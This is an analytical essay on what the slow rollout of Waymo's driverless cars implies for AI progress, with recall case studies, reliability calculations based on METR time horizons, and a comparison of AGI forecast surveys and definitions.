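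- It takes no account of the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks a junction for an hour or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they operate, but weak evidence of how the cars respond to unusual events.

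### The power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns at junctions where the lights are out, as human drivers are supposed to, and it said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation before crossing, and the workers could not keep up. SFist reports that several cars stalled in traffic and contributed to gridlock.

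Remote help works well as long as cars run into trouble independently of one another. At California's usual rate, 1,000 cars averaging 12 miles an hour together make about one request a minute. If a power cut makes 300 of them each ask every ten minutes, the workers get 30 requests a minute. A Waymo car could handle an ordinary fault such as one dark traffic light, but the company had not prepared for hundreds at once.

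The cars had adapted to some extent, since they completed most crossings and requested help when uncertain. Waymo then updated the system to send them information about power cuts, so that they would need confirmation less often.

### The flood in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek.

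So the car had noticed the hazard but made the wrong decision about it. SFist suggests that Waymo may have overcorrected after earlier versions sometimes stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. To stop for floods but not for puddles, a car has to judge the water's depth from clues such as a hidden kerb or how far the water reaches up the wheels of the vehicle in front.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could operate without a driver. A recall of this kind is usually a software change that the company reports to the federal government. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

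Waymo's interim remedy limited the conditions in which its cars could drive but didn't make them better at judging water on the road. The limits may not have been strict enough at first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Cautious people also stay off low roads in a storm, but they can decide to do so themselves, whereas Waymo decided for its cars.

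### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and wait until the lights go off. Although the situation is familiar and the rule is simple, in September 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving off too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, explains how this happened. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo's own update, rather than any change in the buses, created the new condition in this case.

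Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as believing that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district had also asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district's count, which suggests that the fault was not the only cause.

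Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. But the new school year was about three months old by then, so the later changes may have worked. The regulator has yet to decide whether the patch Waymo issued in the recall was adequate.

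### Roadworks on the freeways

Freeways had been a goal of the project since 2009, and Waymo began offering rides on them in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, 2025, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. One passenger told reporters that his car had sped up as it passed the construction signs. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and later recalled the fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), some cars failed to recognise the work zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault,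 in which a sensible rule overrode a more important one.

Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July after making corrections. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Hawkins thought most human drivers would have had no trouble in these situations. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company then suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

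Waymo patched the system in the summer, and in November Waymo and California narrowed the conditions. Waymo's cars still drive on ordinary streets, and the company still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

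## Whether slow progress in driving predicts slow progress elsewhere

Rodney Brooks and Andrej Karpathy both draw conclusions about AI in general from the slow progress of driverless cars. Brooks argues that general AI will take at least as long as driverless cars, a claim that depends on what general AI has to include. Karpathy argues that many other jobs will need the same slow work on reliability. His argument depends on how closely those jobs resemble driving.

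### What the lower bound can date

When Brooks published his argument in 2019, Chris Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for self-driving cars meant some time between 2049 and 2069. Brooks compared this with a survey in a book by Martin Ford, in which 18 experts, including Brooks, gave an average date of 2099 for human-level AI. Brooks had answered 2200, later wished he had said 2300, and called the average "wildly optimistic". Urmson's estimate explains a wait only until 2069. Brooks expected a longer one because he judged driving to be a small part of what people can do, but he gave no calculation for the extra time.

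Urmson's estimate may also be the wrong one to use as a lower bound on general AI, since it seems to include the time the cars take to spread. The relevant date is when the first car can drive anywhere, and such a Level 5 car could exist for decades before others like it were common. Brooks was more realistic than Urmson about the near future, though. Urmson had predicted tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within about five years, and Waymo still has only about 4,000.

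Predicting the arrival of driverless cars from the car companies' progress also assumes that general AI won't come sooner by another route. If general AI includes driving, it can't arrive before driverless cars do, but the two could arrive together. Suppose that in 2030 researchers with no interest in cars build a system that learns any human job as fast as a person. It could learn to drive within weeks, so both would arrive in 2030 and Brooks's bound would still hold.

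This matters more if driving everywhere requires general intelligence. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a short forum post, lists situations that are much harder to handle than following a lane, such as thieves posing as road workers, drivers boxing the car in, and sinkholes. If only a general AI could cope with all of these, it would arrive together with Level 5 cars, and the progress of today's self-driving taxis would be a poor guide to when either will arrive. Brooks wasn't sure whether Level 5 needs general AI. He expected cities to change their roads to make driving easier for the cars.

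Brooks's record as a forecaster is a better reason to take him seriously. He published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reviews 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

One of his predictions has been less accurate. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't fully count it because people help the cars remotely, every few miles according to an estimate he cites. California's figures for summer 2026 show one stop for remote help every 206 miles. This suggests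 that the cars need much less help than he thought, although the two counts may not cover the same events.

Brooks also warns in the scorecard that research ideas and large-scale deployment progress at very different speeds, and that people go wrong when they treat them as the same. This is a good reason to doubt an executive who expects self-driving cars to be widespread within three years of a successful demonstration. It is also a reason not to use the spread of self-driving cars to predict when a research result, such as the first general AI, will arrive.

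### The march of nines

When Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was "not even near done". He will consider it done when people no longer need a driving licence. In about 2014, a friend on Google's project took him on a demonstration drive around Palo Alto. The drive was faultless and he thought a product was very close, but the first driverless service for the public was still six years away.

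He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes about the same amount of work, so if a product needs five nines, an impressive demonstration at 90% leaves about four fifths of the work.

The later nines aren't necessarily easier, even though they involve fewer failures. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every 100 trips, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in every 10,000. The later failures are rarer, so engineers need far more driving to find them, and fixing one helps less with the rest. Karpathy bases the rule on experience, not measurements, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there.

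Karpathy also thinks the cars look more finished than they are. He says Waymo has "moved" the person to where passengers can't see them, although he admits he doesn't know how its system works. Brooks says Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make a profit. In 2025, Karpathy thought they were still uneconomical.

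### How long a nine takes

The march of nines describes an amount of work. Estimating a date from it also requires knowing how long each nine takes, which can be roughly calculated from METR's time horizons.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in much the same way as radioactive atoms decay. For every minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing. If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, then

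P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors gives a curve of the same shape, but he treats the error rate as fixed, while h has grown with each generation of models.

This example uses an h of 16 hours, the minimum METR gave for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The last two columns give the wait until a model can do an eight-hour task at the required success rate if h doubles every four months, which is between METR's fast and slow estimates, or every seven months, which is the slow estimate.

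| Success rate | Longest task at h = 16 hours | Wait, doubling every 4 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 7 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 20 months | 36 months |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 34 months | 59 months |

A model that completes half of two-day tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. But for tasks of the same length, each further nine requires the horizon to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, which takes about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. So even if every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, a system can still gain several in a few years.

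Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months, which is close to the slower rate in this calculation. So Karpathy's experience with cars doesn't imply progress much slower than METR's older trend. The main question is whether the faster trend of recent years will last. Companies have spent much more on each generation of models, so each nine has taken more work than the last, even when it took the same time. If spending stopped growing, the nines would take longer.

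The formula also overestimates the models' 80% horizons. It predicts that they will be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizons, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that they were about 0.2 times as long. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, according to a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. This was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published.

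One model's results could be noise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's figure.

But the pattern isn't limited to one model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had found that for every model, the chance of failing is highest at the start of a task and falls as the task goes on. His version of the curve can be written as

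P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. For AI agents, Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6, with little change as models improved. At that value, the same illustration gives much less encouraging results:

| Success rate | Longest task at h = 16 hours | Wait, doubling every 4 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 7 months | 12 months |
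| 90% | 42 minutes | 14 months | 25 months |
| 99% | 50 seconds | 37 months | 64 months |
| 99.9% | 1 second | 59 months | 103 months |

Each further nine of reliability now takes 5.5 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. At the slower rate, it would be more than eight years before a model could do a day's work with 99.9% reliability, which is close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

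The bottom rows of both tables are too uncertain to rely on. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR's original suite had 170 tasks, so the result at 99% would depend on one or two failures, which a faulty task could cause.

### Where other work differs from driving

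Much work tolerates more errors than driving does because, unlike a lane change, it can be reviewed before it takes effect. For example, a colleague can read a draft contract before anyone signs it. Review makes the finished work more reliable even if the model doesn't improve. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% of the finished work is right.

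Human performance also suggests that driving is an unusually demanding standard. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison were in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or nearly 9,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. In Ord's original model, that gives them a 50% horizon of about 6,100 hours, meaning they have an even chance of driving that long without an injury crash. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks.

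The comparison is rough, since most driving mistakes injure nobody, whereas a program that doesn't work counts as a failure. METR's human testers also lacked the background knowledge that an employee has. But an AI could match people at these tasks with a success rate far below 99.9%, and a car that failed as often as the testers did would be useless. People's success rate does fall more slowly than AI's on very long tasks. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.37 for people, so with the same 50% horizon as an AI, they would succeed more often on much longer tasks and less often on much shorter ones. Ord had suggested earlier that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data may simply mix people of different ability.

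Karpathy replies that mistakes in some software are as serious as mistakes in driving. A flaw in an important program can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel adds that an agent writes code so fast that it would do seven years' worth of human work, and cause any disaster that came with it, in much less than seven years. But Karpathy makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let AI write programs without examining the code closely. His rule therefore applies best to work in which a mistake does harm before anyone can catch it.

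Patel also asked whether the cars were at a disadvantage because they have to react immediately. He guessed that their models had tens of millions of weights, though he said he did not know the real number. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights and can take minutes to answer a question. Karpathy roughly agreed with this comparison, but expected that running AI for large numbers of office workers would also limit how long each model could take to answer.

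Several of Waymo's failures didn't involve a shortage of time, however. The cars that drove off too early from school buses had been standing still. Brooks describes a Waymo car on his street in San Francisco that met a delivery truck with a pallet sticking out over its side. The car tried to squeeze past three times, and each time Brooks walked towards it to make it stop. It finally turned round, and he believes a remote worker had told it where to go. A larger model might have predicted that the truck wouldn't move, so the size of the onboard computer may matter even when the car doesn't need to respond quickly.

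Cost is a more serious problem for the comparison. Each additional robotaxi needs a car, sensors and people to clean and charge it, while another copy of a language model needs only computing power. Karpathy accepted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". The small size of Waymo's fleet is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could spread through office work.

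Regulation is harder to separate from the technology. California's freeway ban, for example, was a legal delay that followed from a technical failure. Karpathy expects other kinds of AI to face their own problems with law, insurance and public hostility, and asks what will be the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars. Such problems could greatly delay the use of general AI but would delay its invention much less.

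Most of the work on driverless cars also took place before today's models existed. Patel argued that engineers had spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving traffic down another road. General-purpose models now learn much of this in training. If so, moving AI into a new profession might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he didn't know how much the models learn from general training alone and still saw many gaps in what they could do.

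Waymo's expansion supports each of them in part. In January 2026, Brooks counted five cities with Waymo service, expected ten by the end of the year, and thought Waymo was unlikely to reach 50 of the 100 largest cities by 2028. By October it was in 15, so it can now open in a new city fairly quickly. But one of the new cities was San Antonio, where a Waymo car drove into a flood in April. A system can learn the ordinary conditions of a new place quickly and still fail in rare ones. The same could happen when an AI system enters a new profession.

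Finally, an AI system might do every desk job before it can drive. Brooks's lower bound would not apply to it, but the march of nines still could, since desk jobs also have rare, high-stakes cases. The likely delay would vary by job. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes an earlier generation of models that completed a little over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes each, but could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

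The models have since become much better at using computers, so slow progress on one kind of task can end quickly. Driving is still a reasonable guide to how long the last part of automating a job could take when a rare mistake can do harm before anyone can correct it, as in running a power grid. It is a much worse guide for translation or market research, where someone can usually check the result before using it.

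## How the definition of general AI moves the forecast date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

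The date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks, but it should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks. If a machine could do everything a nurse does, better and for less money, it could do the nurse's job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains a similar gap in the previous survey by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper about that survey, describes the question as when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which is about whether automation is possible, not whether employers adopt it. The researchers who ran the latest survey say the reason for the gap is unclear. The word "task" may bring easier things to mind than the word "occupation".

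AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions. This gives readers a single forecast but hides how much the wording mattered, since changing it moved the date by more than half a century.

### The main forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project forecasts when the "automated coder", a milestone on the way to general AI, will arrive. The other forecasts in this table are for general AI or something close to it.

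| Forecast | Made in | What counts | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
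| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Not clearly stated until August | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |

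The two medians for the automated coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and clarified that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its November forecast, of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, is for a different milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes its definition of AGI in two ways. A footnote in its report describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree should answer 2040.

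The definitions also differ in whether they require the adaptability on which the case for a long wait depends:

| Forecast | Learning unfamiliar tasks | Physical work | Only listed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not directly | No | No |
| AI Impacts, both questions | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Yes, one video game | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Not directly | Yes, one assembly job | Yes |
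| Automated coder | Not directly | No | No |

A definition of general AI based on replacing workers can require adaptability indirectly. Software engineers constantly work on code that nobody else has seen, so an AI that replaced all of them would have to handle unfamiliar programs like Karpathy's nanochat, whether through fast learning or broad training.

### Two questions on one website

Metaculus offers the clearest comparison because it puts both of its questions to the same community. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions showed about 1,800 forecasters for "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 for the "first general AI system". Many of them are presumably the same people, yet the two medians are more than four years apart. The questions set these tests:

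| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a typed test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for human for two hours with questioners trying to expose it, who can send text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
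| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, having trained on fewer than ten past papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot |

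Both questions require a single system to pass all four tests. The exams are far easier than the research mathematics that GPT-6 Astra can do, so they probably explain little of the gap. The robot and the two-hour conversation are more likely causes, though the medians don't show how much each contributes.

Metaculus's easier question limits the system's practice to fewer than 100 hours of play and fewer than ten past exam papers. Its harder question sets no such limit, so a developer could prepare a robot for the model car with years of simulated assembly. The harder question therefore requires more skills but less adaptability, and its later date is not evidence that adaptability takes longer.

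Both dates also include the delay before somebody runs the tests. The Loebner competition, which awarded prizes for conversation programs, last took place in 2019. An AI system might have every ability on a list for a year or two before anyone assembles the judges and announces a result.

### How much the definition matters depends on the pace

The AI Futures Project gave a simple version of its automated-coder forecast in August 2026. It starts with coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at a leading AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters look at how fast the uplift minus 1 is doubling. If U is the present uplift, A the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d the doubling time, then

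waiting time = d × log₂[(A − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

| Assumption | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| Automated coder at an uplift of 32 | 25 months | autumn 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | autumn 2027 |
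| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months. The present uplift affects the date more, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic staff put it at 4 on average in an internal survey in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

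Definitions matter less to someone who expects rapid exponential progress, because they expect AI to meet each harder standard soon after the last. In January 2026, Lifland's median forecast was early 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035, about three years later, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group treats as AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a much longer gap between software and the rest of work. Their median for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, 20 years before their median for AGI. The superforecasters gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI, while the public did not expect AI to complete the software tasks until 2037.

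Definitions don't explain all of the difference between forecasts, though. Lifland's standard for AGI is stricter than the institute's, since it requires AI to match the top experts. Yet in April he moved his median forecast about a year and a half closer, to about mid-2033, which is roughly 17 years before the institute's experts expected AI to meet the easier standard. The institute's limit on cost, and its requirement that most of the panel agree, might account for a few of those years. Most of the difference must come from disagreement about the pace of progress, including how much AI will speed up AI research.

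### How the forecasts have moved

AI Impacts has the longest series:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years, the forecast wait for a machine that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18, with the biggest change between 2022 and 2023. The gap between the answers to the two questions also shrank, from 105 years to 56. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 under one wording and by 2037 under the other, so the wording affected the median far more than the chance of an early arrival.

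For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues, and this may make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The survey answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

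Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier even faster, then moved slightly later. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. By July 2026 it was October 2032.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because new models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought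 an automated coder would need.

Newspapers covered the December delay widely. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, gives 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence, a later milestone than general AI. The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had mistaken its website's default results, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's view. The group has since replaced those results in its posts.

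The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so a change in the panel can't explain the rise.

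### Why doubts about scaling don't give a date

People who expect a long wait often cite a survey in the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

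The question was about a method, not a year. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may expect the missing idea next spring or in 2090. People may also disagree about which approaches are current. If a company gives a language model a way to keep learning after training, some researchers will call it a new approach and others will call it another improvement to the old one.

A smaller survey shows that doubts about current methods and a short forecast can go together. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks different from those it was originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results:

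| When AGI arrives | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 66.0% |

In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 66.0% said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. These add up to 118.4%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18.4% gave both answers. With only 103 respondents, the survey is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows that some researchers believe a breakthrough is necessary and either expect it soon or think it has already happened.

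Whether AGI already exists, as 22.3% of respondents said, depends heavily on the definition. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on learning efficiency, on a profile of human mental abilities and on DeepMind's levels of AGI, while an economic definition could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results might differ for a newer model. But because the definitions measure different things, a better model could still meet one and fail another.

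### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

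In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast was that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the expected rise had appeared in METR's results less than three weeks after the survey began, although METR had tested the model in March.

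These misses are a reason to suspect that the same forecasters' dates for general AI are too late. But a forecaster can underestimate progress on mathematics and still be right about how long it will be before AI can do the work of a nurse or a judge.

*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. In its scenario, AI reaches human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors. In April 2026 its authors estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Between the two estimates they stopped grading some older predictions, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

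The scenario was right about coding in early 2026 but less accurate about politics and security, its authors judged. In the scenario, the Chinese government brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell, this had not happened. The scenario also gave the leading company stronger security than they thought Anthropic or OpenAI had. They called public awareness of AI their biggest error, because the survey they used to measure it showed no increase. They also concluded that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought at the time.

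Outsiders disagree about whether events are still behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam argues that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. By thezvi's reading of METR's November study of Anthropic, the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam looks at work that OpenAI's staff hand over to agents, while METR's estimate is based mainly on scores from well-specified tests.

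Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten, it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The blog's writer had by then become Kokotajlo's co-author, so this is hardly an independent verdict.

### Ten tasks and a deadline

Most of these definitions leave room to argue about whether general AI has arrived. Marcus and Brundage drew up their ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

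- Watch a new film, follow the plot twists and explain the characters' motives.
- Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
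- Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even.

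The list tests adaptability more directly than most of the forecasts do, because the film, novel and game must all be new. It leaves out physical work and any task that requires improving over months in the same job, which is what Patel found missing.

The test in Brundage's bet is also harder than it first looks. An AI has to do at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten require prize-winning work, so it has to succeed in at least one of those. Hardly any person could do eight, so an AI could match ordinary people across a huge range of work and Brundage would still lose the bet.

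A panel of judges will decide whether AI has passed, because no automatic check can tell a Pulitzer-standard book from a competent one.
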